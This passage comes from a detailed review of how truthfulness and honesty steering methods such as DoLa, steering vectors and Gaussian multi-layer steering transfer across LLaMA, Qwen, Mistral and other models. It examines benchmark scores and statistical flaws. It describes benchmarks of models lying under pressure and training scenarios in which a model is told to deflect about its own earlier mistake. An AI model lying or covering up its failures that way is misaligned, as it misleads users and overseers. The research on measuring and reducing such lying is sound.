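Da Silva and colleagues refitted DoLa to ten base models. For each, they tried four ranges of layers, then six cut-offs with the best range, and reported the combination with the highest MC1 score. They chose the settings on the same questions they used for the final score, which favours DoLa, so the lack of gains is stronger evidence against it. The table gives scores in per cent, without and with DoLa. FACTOR tests whether a model prefers the correct continuation of a news text to several incorrect ones.

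| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama-2-70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama-3-70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen2-7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen2-72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |
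| OLMo-7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |

Only LLaMA-7B, the model Chuang and colleagues used for their preliminary analysis, gained on all three measures. Pythia, a research model from the non-profit EleutherAI, gained on TruthfulQA but lost three points on FACTOR. Its 3.5-point gain on MC1 also comes from the best of several settings, so some of it may be luck.

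Much of the fall in Qwen2-72B's MC2 score, from 63% to 46%, comes from the rule for choosing settings, which picked the cut-off with the best MC1 score. That cut-off was bad for MC2, and with other settings the score fell only to 60%. DoLa still harmed this model, since no setting brought either score up to the baseline.

The result for Qwen2-7B is less clear because the paper gives two different baselines. In the main results, DoLa lowers MC1 from 39% to 37%, but an appendix gives a baseline of 35.5%, which would make the same DoLa score a small gain. All three baseline scores in the appendix match, to four decimal places, the scores another table gives for DoLa with the lower half of the layers. That looks like a copying error, so the drop in the main results is probably real. The baselines of the two 70B Llama models also differ between the tables, by one to two points on MC1, but DoLa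 does not improve MC1 over either baseline.

### The missing softmax

About half of LLaMA-7B's original MC2 gain came from a scoring mistake. Evaluators score a multiple-choice answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. These are never positive, so extra words cannot raise the total. Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax and added up the raw scores instead. According to Da Silva and colleagues, the raw scores were all positive, so every extra word raised the total. At 0.5 per token, for example, a ten-token answer scores 5 and a four-token answer scores 2, regardless of content. This helps on TruthfulQA whenever the true answer is the longest.

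Da Silva and colleagues also scored LLaMA-7B without DoLa but with an artificial length bias, to show how much length alone can affect the results. They made all the model's raw last-layer scores positive, added 20 to each and left out the softmax.

| LLaMA-7B, scores in per cent | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without DoLa | 25.7 | 40.6 |
| DoLa as first reported | 32.2 | 63.8 |
| DoLa with softmax, original cut-off | 25.5 | 44.1 |
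| DoLa with softmax, no cut-off | 31.8 | 52.0 |
| No DoLa, artificial length bias | 31.8 | 61.5 |

With the softmax restored and the cut-off removed, the MC2 gain shrinks from 23 points to 11, and the MC1 gain remains. With the original method's cut-off included, the MC1 gain disappears and the MC2 gain is less than four points. A likely reason is that people wrote the reference answers, and a single word to which the model assigns a low probability is enough for the cut-off to rule out a true answer.

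Even the 11-point gain may overstate the improvement. When Da Silva and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.9, which discards nearly everything but the top token, MC1 fell below the baseline in all ten models. Yet MC2 ended up between 45% and 56% in all of them, a large rise for the weakest models and a large fall for the strongest. MC2 can evidently move towards 50% as a model gets worse at picking the true answer. Because MC2 rose from around 40% to 52% in both LLaMA-7B and Pythia, their MC1 gains are better evidence of improvement.

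The mistake in the original scoring could also have made DoLa seem to generalise across model families. Without the softmax, MC2 rises from 48% to 63% in Mistral-7B, from 49% to 63% in Llama-3-8B and from 40% to 61% in OLMo-7B.

Leaving out softmax does not affect written answers when the model always picks the highest-scoring token, because softmax never changes which token that is. The original gains of 12 to 17 points in written answers therefore stand for the first LLaMA. Da Silva and colleagues did not check whether these gains extend to other model families, because the original GPT-3 judges are no longer available.

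Later results on instruction-tuned models are mixed. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) reports that DoLa improved all three multiple-choice scores of Llama-2-13B-Chat but slightly lowered MC1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhan and colleagues had found no benefit from DoLa in Llama-2-13B-Chat. Differences in evaluation alone could explain this conflict. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) identifies five evaluation choices that can each change the size of a reported difference between methods, and in some comparisons its direction.

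DoLa may also need different layers in later LLaMA models and other model families than in the first LLaMA. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention patterns to guide the choice. On TruthfulQA, its two entropy-based rules select the upper half of the layers in LLaMA-7B but the lower half in Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, although all three models have 32 layers. The paper reports steady improvements over the unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B.

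### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods in the re-test, function vectors and task vectors, do act on activations, but their purpose is to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Models can usually do this when the prompt contains a few worked examples ("France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:"). The vectors are meant to produce the same behaviour without the examples.

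To make a function vector, a researcher runs many prompts with ten examples each and records the average output of every attention head. To find the heads that matter, they insert each head's average into prompts with scrambled examples and check how far it restores the right answer. They then sum the best heads' averages to get the function vector and add it to the residual stream at one layer. A task vector is simpler. The researcher copies the whole activation at one layer from a prompt with five examples and uses it to replace the activation at the same layer in a prompt with no examples.

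Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on all 36 models and task vectors on 29. The 11 tasks covered antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation between English and four other languages. For each model and task, they compared the steered model's accuracy with its accuracy when given five examples. The table shows how many model-task pairs reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

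| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All three rows use the best layer for each pair. The first two differ in the number of heads and the steering strength, which the default settings keep close to the values the method's developers used. The rise from 20% to 52% therefore measures how much is lost by reusing settings instead of refitting them. Even after refitting, almost half the pairs fall short of 90%, and these figures are biased upwards because the search picked the best result on the test examples themselves.

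Some models need far more heads than others. In GPT-J, an older EleutherAI model that the method's developers had relied on, a vector from two of the 448 heads does nearly as well as any on the capitals task. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector has no effect until it includes 128 of the 1,024 heads, and it keeps improving up to 512. Methods that steer a fixed number of heads, as ITI does, may therefore not transfer well between models.

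Function vectors worked better on average in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, especially with many attention heads, while task vectors mostly worked equally well or worse. So whether steering carries over from base to tuned models may depend on the method, even among methods with the same purpose. Model size mattered for task vectors, which worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Function vectors, however, did poorly in the largest Gemma 2 model.

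### What might explain the differences between models

Da Silva and colleagues think that DoLa fails because facts do not emerge gradually across layers. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions through the layers. Both stayed very low through much of the network, then rose sharply at the same layer. If an early layer gives all the plausible tokens about the same tiny probability, dividing by it changes almost nothing once softmax has rescaled the result. This fits the results for Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B, where DoLa works best with no cut-off and even then scores within 0.3 points of the baseline on both MC1 and MC2.

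But the true and false answers also rise at the same layer in LLaMA-7B and Pythia, where DoLa raised the scores. The pattern may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't distinguish the models where DoLa works from those where it fails. Da Silva and colleagues looked for deeper causes in how developers build and train the models.

**Pretraining stages.** Many developers now add a second stage of pretraining, with better data and smaller updates to the weights. This might push the rise in answer probabilities into later layers. Da Silva and colleagues tested the idea on OLMo, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. The late rise was already there after 100 billion of about 2,700 billion tokens, and the second stage made no significant difference. They caution that a test on one model is not conclusive. But there is another reason to doubt the idea, because DoLa also failed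 in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, for which they list no second stage.

**Architecture.** They compared the number of layers and heads, the type of attention, the vocabulary size and several other features, and found no pattern. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B have the same number of layers and heads, layer sizes, type of attention and vocabulary size. Of the features compared, the main difference is that Llama-2-7B can read longer texts. Yet DoLa raised MC1 by six points on LLaMA-7B and by zero, to the nearest point, on Llama-2-7B, so the cause is more likely to be in the training than in the design. Neither model uses grouped-query attention, which Zhan and colleagues suspected in ITI's case, so the pair also counts against it as an explanation for DoLa's failures.

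Gemma-2-9B, which Google trained to imitate a larger model's predictions, stands out because the logit lens gives its top token a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. It was not among the ten models in the DoLa test, so it is unknown whether this affects DoLa.

The last suggestion is that the amount, quality or style of the training data matters. Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and LLaMA-7B on about a trillion, the two smallest published totals among the ten models. Llama 2 was trained on two trillion, Qwen2 on more than seven trillion and Llama 3 on more than fifteen trillion. Mistral AI has not published a figure. DoLa helped only Pythia and LLaMA-7B, which suggests that the amount of data may matter. These two were also among the weakest models on TruthfulQA, but low starting scores can't fully explain the gains, because OLMo-7B started as low as LLaMA-7B and gained nothing.

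The amount of data is probably not a complete explanation either. OLMo showed the late rise after 100 billion tokens, fewer than Pythia saw in total. Models trained on more data also tend to be newer, with different data sources, filters and training recipes. Separating these causes would require training models that differ in only one respect. Da Silva and colleagues did not have the resources for that, and they present all their explanations as hypotheses.

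### Concepts that are easy to steer in both Llama and Qwen

Results agree more across families with ordinary steering vectors. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B-Chat with Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets. Most of these test whether a model would endorse a statement, for instance about seeking power or following a religion, and one is TruthfulQA. Every question has two options. For each model and dataset, they computed a difference-of-means vector from the activations at the two options and added it at multiples from −1.5 to 1.5. They then measured how steeply the model's preference for the target option rose with the multiple, a slope they call steerability.

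Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other. The rank correlation between the two models' steerability scores was 0.77, where 1 means the same order in both models and 0 means no relation. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They also found high correlations between all pairs of models when they added Gemma-2-2B and a 70B Llama.

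Each model had its own vector, so this is evidence that refitting works similarly across families. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. It would still be 1 if every vector worked half as well in Qwen as in Llama. The correlation also covers 40 datasets together, so it doesn't establish that truthfulness in particular is equally steerable in both.

The agreement was weaker when the prompts changed. Tan and colleagues took vectors from ordinary prompts and applied them to prompts with an added instruction for or against the behaviour. For TruthfulQA, the instruction was "You always respond truthfully" or its opposite. The correlation between the two models dropped to 0.59. The change also disrupted Qwen more than Llama. The correlation between a dataset's steerability under ordinary and changed prompts was 0.69 in Qwen and 0.89 in Llama.

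The effect of steering also varied a lot between questions, which the averages don't show. For several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. This is partly because a vector may work better when the target option is labelled A than when it is labelled B, or the reverse, even though Tan and colleagues randomised the labels. The amount of variation between questions was only moderately correlated across the two models (0.47), so a vector that works consistently in Llama may work inconsistently in Qwen.

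The best layer to steer was the same for most datasets within one model but differed between models. The small Llama's was layer 13 of 32 and a 70B Llama's was layer 30 of 80, both about 40% of the way up. Qwen's was layer 21 of 40 and Gemma's was layer 14 of 26, both slightly more than halfway. Steering Qwen at the same relative depth as the small Llama would mean using layer 16, five layers below Qwen's best. Four models are very few, but these results suggest that relative depth may carry over better from small to large Llamas than from Llama to Qwen.

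Model size can also change how many concepts respond to steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 23 concepts, none of them a truthfulness benchmark, in Pythia models of different sizes. Steering worked for five concepts in the 160-million-parameter model and nine in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where the average effect was about 3.4 times as large. Nearly all of the growth came below 2.8 billion parameters.

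## Honesty steering spread over many layers: seven LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models

In December 2025, Góral and colleagues tested an honesty-steering method on seven LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models. They used MASK, which compares a model's statements with and without pressure to lie. Their method adds a vector at every layer instead of just one, and steers most strongly in the middle layers. Honesty rose in all seven models, but by less than half as much in Qwen as in the other two families. In Mistral, a one-layer vector worked better than the multi-layer method.

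### A vector for every layer

The researchers tell the model to act as if it were honest or dishonest and record the activations at the last token of each prompt. At every layer, they use the first principal component of the honest-minus-dishonest differences as the steering vector.

These vectors come from general instructions rather than the benchmark's own answers, so they are less likely to pick up the style of the test than most vectors in the TruthfulQA experiments. But Góral and colleagues used the principal component, which did much worse than the difference of means in Im and Li's comparison. They did not try the difference of means, so a better vector might have produced larger gains.

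The strength of the push follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve over the layers:

α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here ℓ is the layer number, μ is the layer where steering is strongest, and σ sets how widely the steering spreads across layers. For example, in a 32-layer model with μ = 16 and an invented σ of 4, layer 20 is four layers from the centre, so the exponent is −16/32 = −0.5 and the strength is 0.61.

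| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The pushes accumulate in the residual stream. In this example, the strengths of all 32 layers add up to about 10. How much the pushes reinforce each other depends on how closely the layers' vectors align. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) measured this for vectors that change a model's professed traits in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*. Among the most effective layers of Llama-3-8B, the average cosine similarity was 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If the honesty vectors were that closely aligned across all 32 layers, and later layers left the pushes unchanged, the combined push would have a length of about 8.

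The paper is unclear about which parts of the curve the researchers adjusted. They define μ as the middle of the stack, but later describe a search over both μ and σ. They also mention an adjustable height, but the formula always peaks at 1. If the height was fixed, increasing σ both widened the curve and increased the total steering strength. In the example, doubling σ to 8 raises the sum from 10 to about 19.

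### Gains in all seven models

The table gives MASK honesty scores in per cent. All the models are instruction-tuned, and the Mistral model is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For one-layer steering, Góral and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each model.

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Gaussian | Gaussian gain over unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 | +17.1 |
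| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 | +13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 | +17.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 | +14.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 | +6.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 | +6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 | +6.7 |

MASK has 1,000 public examples, so the choice of examples gives the difference between two of these scores a standard error of roughly two points. Every Gaussian gain over no steering is more than three times that standard error.

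Across these seven models, the family predicts the honesty gain from Gaussian steering far better than the number of parameters does. In LLaMA, the steered score rises with size, as Góral and colleagues point out, from 31.1% at 1 billion parameters to 38.0% at 8 billion. The gain, however, is about the same in the smallest and largest models and lower in between. In Qwen, the steered score falls with size, from 34.7% to 30.1%, but the unsteered score falls almost in parallel, so steering adds 6.5 to 6.9 points at every size.

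Even the steered models were openly honest in well under half of the examples. Among the unsteered models that Ren and colleagues tested in early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was openly honest most often, in 47.6% of examples.

### What the honesty score counts

The usual MASK score is one minus the share of lies, so it also rises when a model dodges a question instead of lying. Góral and colleagues seem to have used a stricter score. Ren and colleagues found that the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B gave 18.8% openly honest answers and 23.5% lies, which would make its usual score 76.5%, but Góral and colleagues give 20.8% for the same model. In all six models that both teams tested, the unsteered scores in the table are within about three points of the share of openly honest answers and far below the usual score. The gains therefore reflect an increase in openly honest answers, and evasive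 answers cannot inflate them.

They may not be equally large reductions in lying, though. Llama-3.2-1B lied in only 13.1% of the examples when Ren and colleagues tested it, yet steering raised its honest share by 17.1 points. Even if steering had turned every lie into an honest answer, about four points would have to come from elsewhere. They must come from examples where the model had previously evaded the question or shown no consistent belief. (The two teams used different judge models, so the four points are approximate.)

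This could also explain why Qwen gained less. The unsteered LLaMA models neither lied nor answered honestly in 55–73% of the examples, compared with 26–36% for the Qwen models. If steering mainly makes evasive models commit to an answer, LLaMA had more room to improve. If it mainly removes lies, Qwen should have had more room, because the Qwen models lied more often. The share of lies under steering would help to show which effect is larger, but Góral and colleagues do not report it.

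They also do not say whether steering was on while the models answered the neutral questions used to establish their beliefs. If it was, the vector could have changed the recorded belief as well as the statement under pressure. For example, steering might make a small model's inconsistent answers to neutral questions more consistent, and some of its earlier "no belief" cases would then count as honest.

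The experiment also lacked a control with random directions. MASK prompts often give a model a role with a reason to lie, so any disturbance that made the model worse at playing roles could raise honesty, even if the steering direction had nothing to do with honesty. Li and colleagues ruled out the equivalent explanation for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA by showing that a random direction had almost no effect.

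Góral and colleagues also did not test general ability, so we don't know whether their steering reduces it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), which steered LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models along moral concepts such as care and fairness, suggests that any loss need not be large. In the 11 models tested, MMLU accuracy fell by at most 2.25 points when the push was up to 20% of the typical activation size, and by up to 5.2 points at 40%. But that study steered at one layer, whereas Góral and colleagues steered at many.

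### One layer fails in Qwen and wins in Mistral

One-layer steering raised honesty by 10 to 15 points in the LLaMA models and by 22 points in Mistral. It made no difference in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and lowered the score by about 2.5 points in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each drop is small enough to be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that one-layer steering did not help Qwen.

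Góral and colleagues chose the layer and strength that did best on a quarter of MASK, about 250 examples, so it is odd that the chosen setting could score below the unsteered model. Either every setting they tried lowered honesty on that quarter, or the best one did well there by chance and worse on the rest. Chance is plausible because a score from 250 examples has a standard error of nearly three points and the search compared many settings.

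The failure resembles that of inference-time intervention in Qwen, which Zhan and colleagues overcame by choosing the attention heads differently. Qwen may need more careful steering than LLaMA, but it does not always need steering at more layers. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, added a single vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and beat six other steering methods on TruthfulQA in all three. Their method starts from a difference of means, then removes directions along which unrelated texts also vary, such as topic or style. The Qwen model is from a later generation and the test measures truthfulness rather than honesty, so this does not show that the same vector would work on MASK. But it makes vector quality a plausible reason for the one-layer failures.

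In Mistral, the one-layer vector reached 40.7%, the highest score in the study, against 32.9% for the Gaussian schedule. In principle, the schedule should seldom score that much lower, because a very small σ puts almost all the steering on one layer. The best one-layer setting must have been outside the range of curves that the researchers tried, perhaps because it was far from the middle of the model or stronger than the curve's peak.

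The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to one-layer steering in LLaMA. In the search results that the researchers show for Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting was layer 10 at strength 2, the highest strength shown, so a higher strength might have worked even better. The Gaussian schedule could apply much more steering in total, as in the example where the strengths added up to 10.

### The same total push, distributed differently

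Góral and colleagues separated the effect of the curve's shape from that of its total strength by distributing the same total strength across layers in four ways, in two models. These included a uniform version, which gives every layer the same strength, a random version, which gives each layer a random share, and a box version, which spreads the strength evenly over a band of neighbouring layers around the best single layer.

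| Model | Unsteered | Box | Random | Uniform | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8 | 11.9 | 27.6 | 24.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 23.9 | 29.8 | 31.2 | 33.9 |

The Gaussian schedule worked best in both models, and Góral and colleagues conclude that the shape of the distribution is decisive. That fits the LLaMA result, where the Gaussian beat the next best shape by more than ten points. In Qwen, the Gaussian gained 6.9 points and the uniform version gained 4.2, a difference of 2.7 points that could be chance. For Qwen, spreading the steering over many layers seems to matter more than the exact shape.

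The box version did worse than no steering in both models, but it differs from the Gaussian in more than shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, its band is centred on layer 10, while a Gaussian centred on the middle peaks at layer 16. The box also concentrates the total steering strength in a few layers. A total that works well when spread over all the layers may be far too much for a narrow band, so a weaker box might have helped. Tuning each shape's strength separately would show which shape is best, since holding the total fixed only shows which works best at that total.

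Nelwan and Wicaksono give an example of extra layers causing overshooting. They steered Llama-3-8B and Cohere's Aya-Expanse-8B towards answers that express a wish to create allies. For each number of layers, they picked the layers with the largest average effects and steered each at full strength. The table gives the average probability of the target answer as a percentage.

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
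|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 81.2 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 80.6 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 96.2 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 90.2 |

Steering three layers together made the models do worse than no steering, although each layer helped on its own. Three layers did work when the researchers chose them separately for each question, raising the probability to about 98% in both models. A schedule over many layers therefore needs a total strength and a choice of layers that fit the model, and researchers who use the Gaussian curve still have to find both.

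### Fine-tuning and prompting

Góral and colleagues also compared steering with LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), which builds a similar change into the model's weights. It works as follows:

1. The researcher records how activations differ between honest and dishonest instructions, as for a steering vector.
2. For each training text, the researcher adds a multiple of this difference to the model's activations at some later layers. The result is the target.
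3. Training adjusts a small set of added weights in earlier layers until the model produces activations close to the target by itself.

LoRRA raised honesty from 20.8% to 28.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 29.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Gaussian steering raised it to 38.0% in the LLaMA model and 33.9% in the Qwen model. Both methods gained more than twice as much in LLaMA as in Qwen, so the gap between the families is not specific to the Gaussian schedule. It may come from the honest-minus-dishonest differences that both methods use.

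The researchers describe steering and fine-tuning as complementary, but they tested them only separately. Steering did better than this kind of fine-tuning in two models. The results don't show whether steering would also improve a fine-tuned model.

The comparison does not include simply prompting the model to be honest. Ren and colleagues tested this by putting a short instruction to be honest and truthful in front of each MASK prompt. In Llama-2-7B, the instruction raised the usual MASK score by 12.2 points, compared with 6.6 for LoRRA fine-tuning. In Llama-2-13B, it raised the score by 8.8 points, compared with 13.1 for LoRRA. The Gaussian results use a different score, so they can't be compared directly with these gains, and it remains unknown whether Gaussian steering works better than the instruction.

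On TruthfulQA, at least, steering can beat prompting by a wide margin. Xenos and colleagues found that prompting with an instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's combined score for truth and informativeness from 51.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 79.5% to 71.9%. Their steering method raised the scores to 80.3% and 92.2%, respectively.

### Tuning on the test benchmark

Góral and colleagues set aside a quarter of MASK to choose their steering settings, which is reasonable, but they then report honesty on the entire benchmark, apparently including that quarter. Any luck that helped a setting get chosen would also raise its final score.

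Including the tuning quarter in the overall score probably inflates it only slightly. If the winning setting's score on that quarter was 6 points too high, the overall score would be 1.5 points too high. Tuning alone can't plausibly explain the models' gains. For Llama-3.1-8B's 17.2-point gain to come entirely from the tuning quarter, honesty there would have had to rise by 69 points. Even Qwen-2.5-3B's gain, the smallest, would require a rise of 26 points.

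Luck in the search for settings matters more when the gap between methods is small. In Llama-3.2-1B, the Gaussian schedule beat one-layer steering by 1.8 points. Both methods were tuned by search, so some of the luck cancels out, but a method with more settings to try has more chances to score well by luck.

Nelwan and Wicaksono separated their data more cleanly. For each trait, they used 700 statements to compute the vectors, 200 to choose layers and train their predictors, and another 100 for the final test. MASK would allow a similar split, since its public part alone has 1,000 examples and Góral and colleagues did not need any of them to compute their vectors. Ren and colleagues also hold back 500 examples to detect overfitting.

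A held-out part of MASK would still contain the same kinds of pressure as the part used for tuning, so settings that suit invented press officers and salesmen might not suit other situations in which models lie. Góral and colleagues list their reliance on one benchmark and one judge among their limitations. The judge was gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which they ran with some randomness, so its verdicts could differ between runs.

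### Six of seven, or five of seven

Góral and colleagues write in their abstract that the Gaussian schedule beat both no steering and one-layer steering in six of seven models, but in their conclusion they write that it beat one-layer steering in five of seven. Their chart supports the figure of six, with Mistral as the only exception. They also report gains of at least ten points over no steering in two models, but the chart shows such gains in four.

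Whether the Gaussian schedule won on five or six of the seven models affects how easily chance could explain the result. A sign test is the simplest way to check. If the two methods were equally good, each model would be a fair coin toss between them, and seven tosses have 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes. The Gaussian schedule wins all seven tosses in 1 of these outcomes, exactly six in 7, and exactly five in 21.

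- The probability of at least six wins is (1 + 7)/128 = 8/128, or about 6%.
- The probability of at least five wins is (1 + 7 + 21)/128 = 29/128, or about 23%.

Six wins would be fairly unusual if the methods were equal, though they just miss the customary 5% threshold. Five wins would be unremarkable.

The sign test ignores the size of each difference. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which gives larger differences more weight, for comparing two methods on many data sets. The same calculation works for many models on one benchmark. The Gaussian schedule's 7.8-point loss in Mistral is the third largest of the seven differences. A result at least this favourable to the Gaussian schedule would occur by chance in 10 of 128 cases, or about 8%.

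The seven models are also not independent, though both tests assume they are. Meta made the 1B and 3B models by cutting parts out of Llama-3.1-8B and training what was left to imitate the predictions of the 8B and 70B models, according to its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024). All three LLaMA models in the study therefore derive from the same weights. The three Qwen models share a generation and a developer, and they responded almost identically. The Gaussian schedule beat one-layer steering in two families and lost in the third. If each family counts as one result and the two methods are equally good, the Gaussian schedule would win in at least two of the three families half the time.

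The evidence that the Gaussian schedule beats no steering is much stronger. It won in all seven models, which has a probability of 1/128, or 0.8%, under the same assumptions. Counting by family gives three wins out of three, which has a probability of 1/8. Here, though, the size of the gains is more informative than the number of wins, because each gain is too large to be an accident of which examples were sampled. The method therefore raised the score in every model tested. When refitted, it works in at least some LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models. Three families are too few to predict how often it would work in others, and the single Mistral model is little evidence about Mistral's other releases.

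### How far "model-agnostic" goes

The results support Góral and colleagues' claim that their method is model-agnostic, provided it is refitted to each model. Apart from the best one-layer setting for Llama-3.1-8B, they do not publish the settings that worked best in each model, so it is unclear whether settings can be reused. If the same relative width worked best in all seven, that would be good evidence that the schedule can move to a new model without another search, but if the best widths differed greatly, each new model would probably need its own search.

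A fixed steering strength would also be hard to reuse across models because their activations differ in size. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compared 14 models and found that activation sizes varied by orders of magnitude, so it set the strength as a fraction of the typical size at each layer. Xenos and colleagues similarly scale the strength to each token's activation. The Gaussian formula does not adjust for activation size.

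A fixed centre might not suit every model either. For the moral concepts, the researchers' tests of general ability used layer 14 in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, layer 3 of 28 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, and layer 18 in the base version of the same Qwen model. A Gaussian centred on layer 14 with a σ of 4 would steer layer 3 at only 2% of its full strength. Honesty may behave differently from moral concepts, but these results give reason to doubt that the middle is always the right place to steer.

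The same experiments suggest that Qwen's small honesty gains may be related to instruction tuning. The researchers measured how much a model's answers to a moral questionnaire changed at a given relative steering strength. Instruction tuning raised this responsiveness from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but cut it to between a quarter and a half of its original level in all four Qwen models. This would fit the honesty results, where tuned LLaMA and Mistral models gained much more than tuned Qwen models. The TruthfulQA results from Zhan and colleagues fit less well, because the base model gained more than the tuned one in both LLaMA and Qwen.

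Góral and colleagues did not steer any base models, so we cannot tell from their results whether the gap between the families already existed after pretraining. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters. Other researchers first tried honesty steering on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA in 2026.

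## One honesty-steering method on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, refitted one honesty-steering method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, steering at a single layer. The method raised honesty on the MASK benchmark by 22 to 28 points in Llama and by 13 to 16 points in Qwen, but the best layer to steer and the damage to general ability differed between the two models.

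### A direction from the model's own cover-ups

Herbster and colleagues used 50 training scenarios in which a model has to report its own failure. A system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review. The affected user then asks about the mistake. Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in whether the closing instruction tells the model to report truthfully or to deflect.

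The model answers both versions. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each reply, which gives 50 honest and 50 dishonest points. They then fit a logistic regression, a probe that estimates how likely an activation h is to come from an honest reply:

P(honest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The steering direction v is the probe's weight vector w scaled to length 1. The projection ρ = v·h measures how far an activation h lies along that direction. When ρ equals the threshold m = −b/‖w‖, the probe assigns equal probability to honest and dishonest.

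In Llama, a difference of means gives nearly the same direction as the probe, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. In Qwen the average is 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to more overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen. They chose the probe mainly because it also supplies a threshold, which a difference of means does not.

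### Three rules for moving an activation

With the direction and the threshold in hand, they compared three ways to steer:

- **Fixed rule:** add the same vector to every token, h′ = h + αΔv. Here Δ is the gap between the average honest and the average dishonest projection, so α = 1 moves an activation by one full gap.
- **Target rule:** if ρ < m, move the activation to a set projection s, so that h′ = h + (s − ρ)v. The target is s = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest projections. If ρ ≥ m, do nothing.
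- **Mirror rule:** if ρ < m, reflect the activation across the threshold, h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v. With α = 1 it lands as far above the threshold as it was below, and a larger α overshoots. If ρ ≥ m, do nothing.

*Four Bridges* (2026), which measures deception in a multi-agent game, reuses the Qwen vector and reports its statistics at layer 32. Honest replies have an average projection of 2.62 (standard deviation 0.55), dishonest replies average −2.76, and the threshold is almost exactly zero. The table applies the rules to three example projections, using the strengths Herbster and colleagues chose for Qwen.

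| Projection before steering | Fixed (α = 5) | Target (α = 36) | Mirror (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 (clearly dishonest) | 24.9 | 22.4 | 14.0 |
| −0.1 (just below the threshold) | 26.8 | 22.4 | 0.7 |
| 2.6 (typical honest reply) | 29.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

These are very strong pushes. At α = 36, the target rule aims for a point 36 standard deviations above the honest average, well beyond where honest activations normally lie. The push is somewhat less extreme than this for single tokens, which vary more than the whole replies used to compute the statistics. The target and mirror rules are gentler than the fixed rule mostly because they leave many tokens unchanged.

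### The two models side by side

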